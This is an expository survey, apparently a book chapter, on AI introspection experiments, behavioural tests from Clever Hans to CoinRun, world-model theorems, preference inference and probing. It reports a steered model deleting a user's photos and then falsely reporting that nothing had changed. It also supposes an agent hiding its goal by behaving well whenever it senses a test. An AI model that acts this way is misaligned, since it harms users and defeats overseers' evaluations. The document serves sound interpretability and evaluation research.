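In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so it could affect the wording directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before questioning the model. They wrote both sides of an opening exchange in advance and injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, processed that text. A language model stores some of its activations for earlier text and uses them when processing later text. The words were the same with and without the injection, so after it ended, its only trace was in these stored activations.

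The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes", rather than sampling answers. With no background information, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a passage to the prompt that explained how a model can access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this passage, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

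The results from other versions of the prompt are evidence against the idea that the model needed correct information about itself. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so chance is 50%. It was 70% when the prompt combined the informative passage with a true description of the experiment, and 84% when it combined the same passage with a false claim that the researchers had retrained the model's weights. Accuracy was also 84% when the prompt gave meaningless filler text and then asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the informative passage lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

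The rise to 39.9% therefore shows that a report can depend strongly on the prompt, for reasons nobody yet understands. The vague question is also an easier test, because a trace of "bread" left in the activations may make bread salient, and the model can then name it without detecting that its activations were altered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also converted the activations at intermediate layers into word probabilities. On injected trials, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the output, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also conclude that models report less than they could. When they removed the activation patterns associated with refusing requests, detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%,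 according to figures given by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

We would expect a looser criterion to produce both more hits and more false alarms, as it would if the guard's manager withdrew the threat to his pay. A false-alarm rate of zero is too imprecise to show that only the criterion changed. Still, a model's "no" answer is weak evidence that its activations held nothing to report.

### Something happened, but what?

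Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that a model that notices an injected concept mostly doesn't know which concept it is. On their account, the model detects that something unusual has happened, and injecting a concept such as "bread" separately makes the word "bread" more likely, as it would in any conversation. When the model names the right concept, it does so because the word has become more likely, not because it has recognised the concept.

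Researchers injected 821 concepts into two very large open models and examined the models' wrong guesses about which concept had been injected. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen3-235B named, 74.8% were "apple". The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. A model with partial access to the content should make related mistakes, such as "lake" for "ocean".

Two further results distinguish detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. This fits a model that quickly says "apple" unless the injection has had time to push it towards the right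 word.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found a partial exception among models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a plain grey image and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. They injected a concept while the model answered. A model counted as naming the concept only if it reported the concept as a thought and not as something in the image.

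| Study | Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 51 |
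| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |

Lederman and Mahowald's rates exclude incoherent answers, and each rate comes from the layer where it was highest. If half of all trials contained an injection and the false alarm rate really were zero, Qwen3-235B's yes/no answers would provide about 0.34 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether a trial contained an injection.

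Gemma named the concept on most of the trials where it detected anything, but a comparison between two prompts is more telling. Gemma wrote the exact concept word on 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts. With the same injection, it did so on 3.3% of trials when the prompt didn't mention thoughts and asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. If the injection merely made Gemma more likely to write the word regardless of the prompt, the two rates should have been similar.

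Lederman and Mahowald could reply that a question about injected thoughts makes a model more willing to write a word that doesn't fit the context. That would explain the difference even if the model didn't recognize that the word came from an injection. Whatever access Gemma has is also easily disturbed. It reported seeing the injected concept in the blank grey image on 22.7% of trials. With an unrelated object in view, its success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. When the prompt was reworded and nothing was injected, it still claimed injected thoughts for 93% of the object pictures, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

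The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the content of an injected pattern can affect whether a model detects it even if the model can't name that content. Random patterns of the same relative strength never made Gemma report an injected thought. Lindsey had to make random patterns much stronger than his concept patterns before Claude Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. So detection depends on a pattern's content as well as its strength. These models respond best to patterns that already represent something in the model, and Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

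An injection can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to questions that aren't about its own state. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, injections at many layers made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, a strong injection led it to claim on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injections more often than that at the same layer, so it has some sensitivity to them, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

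### Does noticing an anomaly count?

Some researchers would not call any of this introspection. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Shashwat Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires a further computation about the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues found that models that report injections cannot reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text. Similarly, a person who jumps at a bang may not know whether she heard it or imagined it.

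Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend the wider use of "introspection" in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They argue that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change, does not pass through written text, and is not just a direct translation of the change into words. To study how such reports arise, they gave models a text containing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer immediately with that word's label or "none", so it could not get clues from earlier text in its own answer.

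Three modestly sized models chose the right label on 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. On trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" only 63% to 89% of the time, so they raised many more false alarms than the models in the open-ended experiments. Zou and colleagues also kept only the concepts that the models located best in preliminary runs, so a random sample of concepts would give lower scores.

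The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible for these reports. An *attention head* is a component that fetches information from earlier words in the text. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a change. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, helped determine which label the model chose. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, that word's label became the most frequent answer.

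This result shows that reporting a change and reporting its location depend on different components, much as Lederman and Mahowald inferred for detecting and naming. It doesn't settle how much content a model can access, because the router heads carry a location and not a concept. Whether or not we reserve "introspection" for something richer, these reports track whether an injection took place, and sometimes where, better than they track what was injected.

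### A state that changes choices but not reports

Other studies find almost no sensitivity in the reports. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Using their answers to pick the altered run from a pair of one altered and one untouched run would have succeeded 50.07% of the time, which is chance. These models were smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues' models had between 4 and 12 billion weights. The task and the choice of what to inject evidently matter as well.

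A follow-up, Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), tested reports of pain, a state with serious consequences. Tagliabue and colleagues had identified an activation pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. Ferrara added this pattern to Llama and Qwen models while they answered neutral questions. He then asked them what had changed and had them choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. To find out what the models could learn from their words alone, he also had them read their altered answers without the added pattern.

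Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. The smaller models never named it in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of 120 when its own altered words were its only evidence. The results hardly changed when Ferrara kept the pattern active during the question and the answer, and no model then named pain in more than 1.9% of trials at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used.

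The same pattern strongly affected what Qwen2.5-32B did. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern. A probe could tell the two patterns apart almost perfectly from the activations just before the report. After a little extra training on 80 tasks, the models correctly reported the injected emotion on 40 new tasks, even though the text they read was the same in every condition. So the activations contained the information needed for a correct report, but the models did not report it without the extra training.

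"Pain" may not be the right label for this pattern. When Ferrara asked Llama to complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pattern at its usual strength led to words such as "guilty" and "worthless" in 9 of 10 completions. Words for physical pain never appeared. A model might therefore be right not to call the pattern pain. But Qwen2.5-32B answered every time that nothing had changed, which is wrong whatever the pattern is called.

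### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might also know facts about itself without reading any current state. In a 2025 study, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to make the same predictions from records of the first models' behaviour. The models predicting themselves were more accurate. This result nearly meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard, under which a self-report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say.

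Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested models' knowledge of language and allowed for how similar the models were. A model predicts another model better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. Lederman and Mahowald point out that some of the models tested were fairly small, and that the study looked at linguistic knowledge rather than choices in imagined situations. The results are therefore compatible with Binder's, but they suggest that Binder's models may have predicted themselves better simply because of this similarity.

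Lindsey's interpretation of the evidence is roughly that a model has privileged use of its own learned concepts, but can use them to predict its behaviour without any awareness of its processing. Similarly, a woman can predict what she would order at a restaurant by imagining the menu and seeing what appeals to her. Her prediction will probably be better than a stranger's, but she reached it by making a choice and may not have looked up an existing preference.

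Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to the attributes of the options. The models could then state those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Plunkett and colleagues had set the weights through training, so they knew roughly what the right answers were, unlike researchers who have to infer people's weights from their choices.

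### From injected states to ordinary ones

Models don't encounter concept injection in training or normal use, and Lindsey says it is unclear how his results translate to more natural conditions. A model might detect injected patterns well but be unable to describe the states it produces itself, or the reverse. But Lindsey also observes that whatever detects injections must have developed during training for some other purpose.

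One of his experiments suggests what such a purpose could be. He asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence unrelated to bread, but forced the reply to be "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. When he repeated the trial but injected the "bread" pattern into Claude's activations before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the same pattern after the word did not have this effect.

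These results suggest that Claude checks the word against its earlier activations, even when nothing is injected. This is the best evidence here that an ordinary report can depend on an ordinary internal state. However, once Claude had accepted "bread", it invented a reason for having thought of it, much as people did when the experimenter handed them a photograph they had rejected. The effect was also strongest at a different layer from the one where Claude best detected injected thoughts. Claude probably uses separate mechanisms for the two reports, so success at one kind of report is little reason to trust another.

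In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied states that arise in conversation without anyone injecting them. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of up to 27 billion weights. At each turn, they used probes to estimate from the model's activations how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. They also asked the model, in a side copy of the conversation, to rate each state from 0 to 9.

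Pushing the activations along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. By Lindsey's standard, the ratings are therefore at least partly grounded. But they reflected very little of the state the model had been in before the question. Even where rating and probe were reliably related, a probe reading taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, while one taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%.

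The question shifted the state between the two readings, moving the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in a normal conversation. A question about the length of the model's last reply moved it just as far, so the shift wasn't caused by asking about feelings. The ratings also distinguished poorly between the states. A rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness.

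A model's earlier activations are still stored when someone asks about them, whereas a person's mood may be gone by the time they are asked about it. Qwen could use its stored activations when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked about an injection that had already ended. Martorell and Bianchi looked for signs that their models did the same when rating themselves, but found no strong evidence. Unless someone shows otherwise for a particular model and question, a happiness rating of 7 is better evidence of the model's state as it began to answer than of its state during the conversation.

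## Behaviour when conditions are changed

Animals and many machines can't report their internal states, so we have to infer what those states track from behaviour. We list the things an internal variable could plausibly stand for, set up situations in which those things no longer vary together, and see which one the behaviour follows.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to read, add and give the day of the week for a date, tapping a hoof to answer. He also answered correctly when people other than his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, questioned him, which counts against a simple trick. Whatever guided the taps evidently carried information about the right answer. But as long as the questioner knew that answer, Hans could have been following either the answer or the questioner, because the two were correlated as reliably as species and fur colour in the cat and dog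 pictures.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing whether the horse Hans could answer questions when nobody present knew the answer. When the questioner knew which number was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. The men repeated each test once they knew the answer, and he then got 29 of 31. The two kinds of test alternated, so tiredness or a bad mood can't explain the difference.

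Von Osten believed that his horse Hans could hear a question even if the questioner only thought it. When he tried to block the horse's hearing, for example with lined ear-muffs, Hans answered wrongly in 19 of 20 tests. Hans answered correctly in all 28 tests in which von Osten thought the horse could hear. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans sometimes answered correctly even when he supposedly couldn't hear. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's own expectations had produced the earlier results. Changing the conditions is therefore not a sufficient test if the experimenter knows which result to expect and the agent can detect that expectation.

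The results were clearer when Hans wore large blinders. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could certainly see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. He wore the blinders in all of these tests, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. Pfungst discovered what Hans was looking at by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and when the taps reached the right number they jerked their heads up very slightly without meaning to.

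Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he leaned forward, Hans began to tap even if nobody had asked a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst stayed bent until then. These tests are better evidence than the ones with uninformed questioners, because both candidates predict a definite number of taps and the numbers differ. Hans's taps tracked the questioner's head, and "the right answer" is an equally good label only if E is limited to informed questioners standing where Hans could see them.

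### A coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a similar case in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere after training, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still handled the obstacles competently, so it had not simply stopped working in unfamiliar surroundings.

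The agent headed for the end of the level, or perhaps just moved right. One could test which by moving the end as well as the coin. We can't tell from the experiment whether the agent had a variable for the coin's position, because it may have registered the coin without acting on it.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks of the kind used for language on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Given a starting point and a destination, each network predicted the turns one by one. For new pairs of places, the network trained on shortest routes gave a shortest route 97% of the time, and almost every turn it predicted was legal.

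Legal turns are weaker evidence than they seem that an agent has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Good directions seem to require a variable for the taxi's current intersection. The alternative is that the network continues familiar patterns of turns. To separate the two, the researchers took different routes that arrive at the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network that follows the intersection should accept the same ones. They also replaced some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones, like a driver meeting roadworks, and checked whether it still reached the destination by legal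 turns. Here are the results for three kinds of training data:

| Trained on | Score for treating the same intersection alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

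The low score in the second column may be justified for the network trained with simulated traffic. The route so far is a clue to where the traffic is, so it may be useful to treat two routes to the same intersection differently. The detour results are harder to justify, since a taxi driver who knows the streets can recover from one wrong turn.

Even the network trained on random wandering represented the city inaccurately. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map they reconstructed from those was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes therefore came at least partly from an inaccurate map.

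A probe could read the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases, even for the network that performed worst on detours. So the activations contained information about location on ordinary routes, but the network's failures on detours show that it did not use this information as a person reading a map would.

Training data that covers unusual situations evidently helps. In Othello, the same researchers found that a network trained on championship games failed at once when they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly. The artificial games include many positions that good players avoid, just as random driving takes a taxi down streets that no sensible route would use.

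### Orbits without gravity

One can also change the task and see how the agent extends what it has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for). But good predictions of positions don't require any idea of gravity. The astronomer Johannes Kepler made them by describing orbits as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force

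F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. On five samples of solar systems, they obtained five different formulas. All were wrong, and three did not contain the distance. A comparison model given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time. In a broader test with 100 made-up tasks, the network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

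An Othello experiment in the same study suggests what such networks track instead. A network originally trained only to predict the next move was trained further to draw the board from a list of moves. It often drew the wrong board, but one with exactly the same legal moves as the true board. "Which moves are legal" is therefore a better label than "the position on the board" for what the network carried over to the new task.

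Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network a separate symbol for each, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

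Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. Their networks then learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted a network to the most recent positions, they found that it represented Newtonian forces. Over short intervals, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, so a network that sees only those has to use forces, while one that sees a long stretch of orbit can continue the curve without using them.

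This explains the original failure without overturning it, and shows that this type of network can represent forces if the training makes it hard to do without them. The two studies also rely on different evidence. Liu and colleagues base their claim on the networks' internal representations and describe the earlier finding as though it were about those too, but Vafa and colleagues tested what their network did after further training. Their test has its own weakness. Further training changes the network, so the test shows what the network learns easily and not exactly what its variables tracked beforehand.

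### What competence can prove

The taxi and orbit networks did one task well and related tasks badly. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent must have information about how its environment works to do well at a wide enough range of tasks. In the theorem, a "world model" is a list of estimates, one for each probability P(s′ | s, a) that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. People also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

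The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that never change. The agent can always see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to bring about some state or action, either now, in the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal's *depth*, n, is the length of its longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and tell her it is broken".

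An agent is any fixed rule, however designed or trained, that turns a goal and the history so far into an action. It has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot can push a sticky greenhouse door, and each push opens the door with probability 0.7. An outsider who doesn't know this number can extract it from the robot's choices:

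1. Ask the robot to push the door 100 times, closing it after each success, and offer it two ways to succeed. Either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times.
2. Have the robot commit itself at the start, for instance by turning left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".
3. Repeat the request with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note where the robot switches.

When r is small, "more than r" is nearly certain. A perfect robot switches to "at most r" when that becomes the more likely result, at r = 70, so the outsider learns that the probability is about 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of one half may choose the less likely result, but only if it is at least half as likely as the other. It therefore has to switch somewhere between 68 and 72, so the outsider still gets a good estimate.

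*General agents contain world models* turns this procedure into a general bound. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability P = 0.7 and goal depth n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. If the second agent can handle goals of depth 1,001 at the same failure rate, its bound also falls to 0.065. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information if the goals it can handle are long enough. The bound is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.001 and n = 101, it allows even a perfect agent an error of 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

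With n = 1 the formula gives no bound. A separate theorem proves that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even a perfect one. For example, a robot that tries to open the door with its next action only has to know which action is most likely to open it. The taxi networks pursued one destination at a time, so they are not a counterexample.

Real agents rarely meet the assumption of a minimum success rate on every goal. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Cifuentes has since proved that a model can also be reconstructed from the behaviour of less general agents.

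All of this information is in the *policy*, the complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. One robot might store the number 0.7 and calculate with it, while another might look up its action in a table with an entry for every goal and history. If they behave identically, the outsider recovers 0.7 from both, although the second robot has no variable for how sticky the door is. *General agents contain world models* therefore does not claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. Failure also doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, since an agent may know its environment well and plan badly.

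### One policy, many motives

In the door example, the outsider sets the goal and assumes that the robot pursues it competently. With people, we usually have to guess both the goal and how competently they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a *reward function* R, which gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into a policy π. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R).

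Suppose the greenhouse guard investigates noises early in the night, ignores them near the end of his shift, and stays in his chair when all is quiet. At least five explanations fit:

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Catching intruders | Sensibly, until he gets tired |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that produces these actions whatever he values |
| Exactly the actions he takes | Always the most valuable action |
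| Avoiding exactly the actions he takes | Always the least valuable action |
| Letting intruders escape | Always the opposite of what a sensible but tired man with that aim would do |

The general proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that outputs the policy π regardless of it. Testing the guard in more situations doesn't help, because the policy already specifies the guard's behaviour in every situation, and all five explanations predict that same behaviour. The method that exposed Hans can separate explanations only if they predict different behaviour in at least one situation.

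The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner p and the reward function R. Applying p to R gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations in the middle of the table need only that policy program plus a line or two, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible explanation must also specify how much of the guard's late inactivity is tiredness and how much is preference. The last explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a guard who wants to catch intruders from one who wants them to escape.

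Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are complicated. They point out that views about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person on different occasions, so a description of someone's biases must contain many details that the person's behaviour doesn't determine.

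People nevertheless explain one another's behaviour every day and often agree on the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes, and that these did not come from observation alone. We can reject the last explanation of the guard's behaviour because we assume that nobody plans that way. An investigator who relies on such an assumption should state it, because more data about behaviour can't confirm it.

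### What a bet reveals

Belief and desire trade off in a similar way, even for someone who plans perfectly. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs by the bets a person would accept, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and values from consistent choices. The basic idea is that if the guard would rather be paid £10 when there is an intruder than when there isn't, he thinks an intruder is more likely than not.

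This holds only if the money is worth the same to him either way. Let p be his probability for an intruder, u₁ the value to him of each pound if there is one, and u₀ its value if there isn't. He prefers to bet on an intruder if

p × u₁ > (1 − p) × u₀

A guard with p = 0.5 who values the money equally in both cases has no preference between the bets. A guard with p = 0.2 also has no preference if he would lose his job after a break-in and would then value each pound four times as much, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Offering different sums on each side doesn't distinguish the two guards, since both would compare the sums in the same way.

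Ramsey's solution was to start with an event the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss, and use bets on it to measure how much he values other things. Savage's theory requires that the value of a prize not depend on which state of the world is real. These conditions are reasonable for small bets on the weather, but clearly doubtful for a guard betting on a burglary.

Even if only one set of probabilities fit a person's behaviour, it would describe what the person acts on, and might have little to do with the facts. *General agents contain world models* observes that one may be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts entirely at random and has learned nothing about its environment.

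### Can we bet with a language model?

Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that these methods fail for language models. We can offer a model a dollar if it rains, or promise to pay it by a proper scoring rule, but it can't receive the money and there is little reason to think it would care. They were also unsure whether models have preferences at all. In their account, a model's behaviour consisted of producing text, without long-term planning or a body to act with. They recommended looking inside the model instead, because researchers can read and alter everything in it and return it to the same starting state for every question.

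The point about money still holds, but the description of models' behaviour is out of date. Developers now use language models as agents that work on a task for hours, searching files, running programs and trying another approach when one fails. Suppose such an agent has to repair a program and has time to examine only one of two files. As long as it is trying to repair the program, the file it opens is evidence of where it expects to find the fault. Its instructions give it that goal, so it doesn't need money of its own.

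The either-or procedure with the sticky door works in the same way and can be adapted to mistaken beliefs. For this, *General agents contain world models* assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model, instead of assuming that it nearly always does as well as possible in the real world. The same choices then reveal that model, with the same error bound, even if the model is false. The adapted procedure requires much less of the agent than Savage's axioms, which require it to rank all the options rather than just choose one. However, the procedure assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't also be evidence that the agent has one.

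How to interpret the agent's behaviour then depends on whether it is pursuing the goal in its instructions. If it opens the wrong file, it may be mistaken about the fault, or it may habitually open whichever file comes first, as the CoinRun agent habitually ran to the end of the level. Swapping the order of the files can test for such a habit. A concealed goal is harder to rule out, because the agent could behave normally whenever the files look like part of a test.

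A language model can also pick up unintended hints from the person who writes its instructions. If she knows which file contains the fault, she may describe that file a little more fully, and the model may pick it from her wording alone. The remedy is to have the instructions written by someone who doesn't know the answer, just as Pfungst had Hans questioned by people who didn't know it.

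## Decoding a variable from internal activity

While Pfungst had to work out what the horse Hans was following from the horse's behavior, a researcher with access to a neural network's internals can record every number it computes. The numbers aren't labeled, so the usual way to search them for a particular quantity x is to train a probe.

### From activations to a verdict

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations carry information about whether a sentence is true.

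1. Collect sentences whose truth we know, such as "Tripoli is in Libya" and "Tripoli is in Norway".
2. Run each sentence through the model and record its activation h at one layer, usually at the last word, because by then the model has read the whole sentence.
3. Label each activation with the value of x, here 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. Fit the probe's weights to some of these examples, leaving the model unchanged.
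5. Test the probe on sentences it has not seen, ideally about other subjects.

A *linear probe* is a linear decoder, and for a yes/no question it turns its weighted sum into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two true sentences produce the activations (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2), and two false ones produce (−1.1, −2.1) and (−0.9, −1.9). The averages are (1, 2) for true and (−1, −2) for false. A simple choice of weights is the difference between the averages, (2, 4), which we can halve to (1, 2). The averages lie equally far from zero, so b = 0. A new sentence with the activation (0.9, 1.5) then scores 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9, and σ(3.9) is 0.98, so the probe classifies it as true. More often, a program adjusts the weights step by step until the predictions fit the labels.

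The probe's only input is the activation, so by the data-processing inequality the activation carries at least as much information about x as the probe's outputs do. If half the test sentences are true and the probe correctly classifies 82% of the true ones and 82% of the false ones, the activation carries at least 0.32 bits of information about whether a sentence is true. We learn less when a probe fails, because another one might have succeeded.

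### Whose accuracy is it?

A powerful enough probe could learn almost any task from activations that preserve the words the network has read, just as a probe might work out an Othello position from the recorded moves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's success might come from the probe's own learning.

They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from its activation in ELMo, a language network from 2018. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The control scores in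 the last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Probe | Activations from | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, cut to 10 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
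| Linear | An untrained network fed with ELMo's word codes | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a neural network added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the extra power mostly helped the probe memorise. High accuracy alone also doesn't show that a network has learned how words combine. The network in the last row had learned nothing about this, yet the probe still reached 96.3%, presumably because most words have a usual part of speech and the probe only had to recognise the word.

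Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who popularised linear probes in 2016, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Hewitt and Liang compare probes instead to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own capacity to learn as well as on the activity it is given.

Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" in English can be a noun or a verb. It also objects that the best solver for the control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so we can't subtract it as the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic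 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short an encoding of the labels can be, given the activations, which does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

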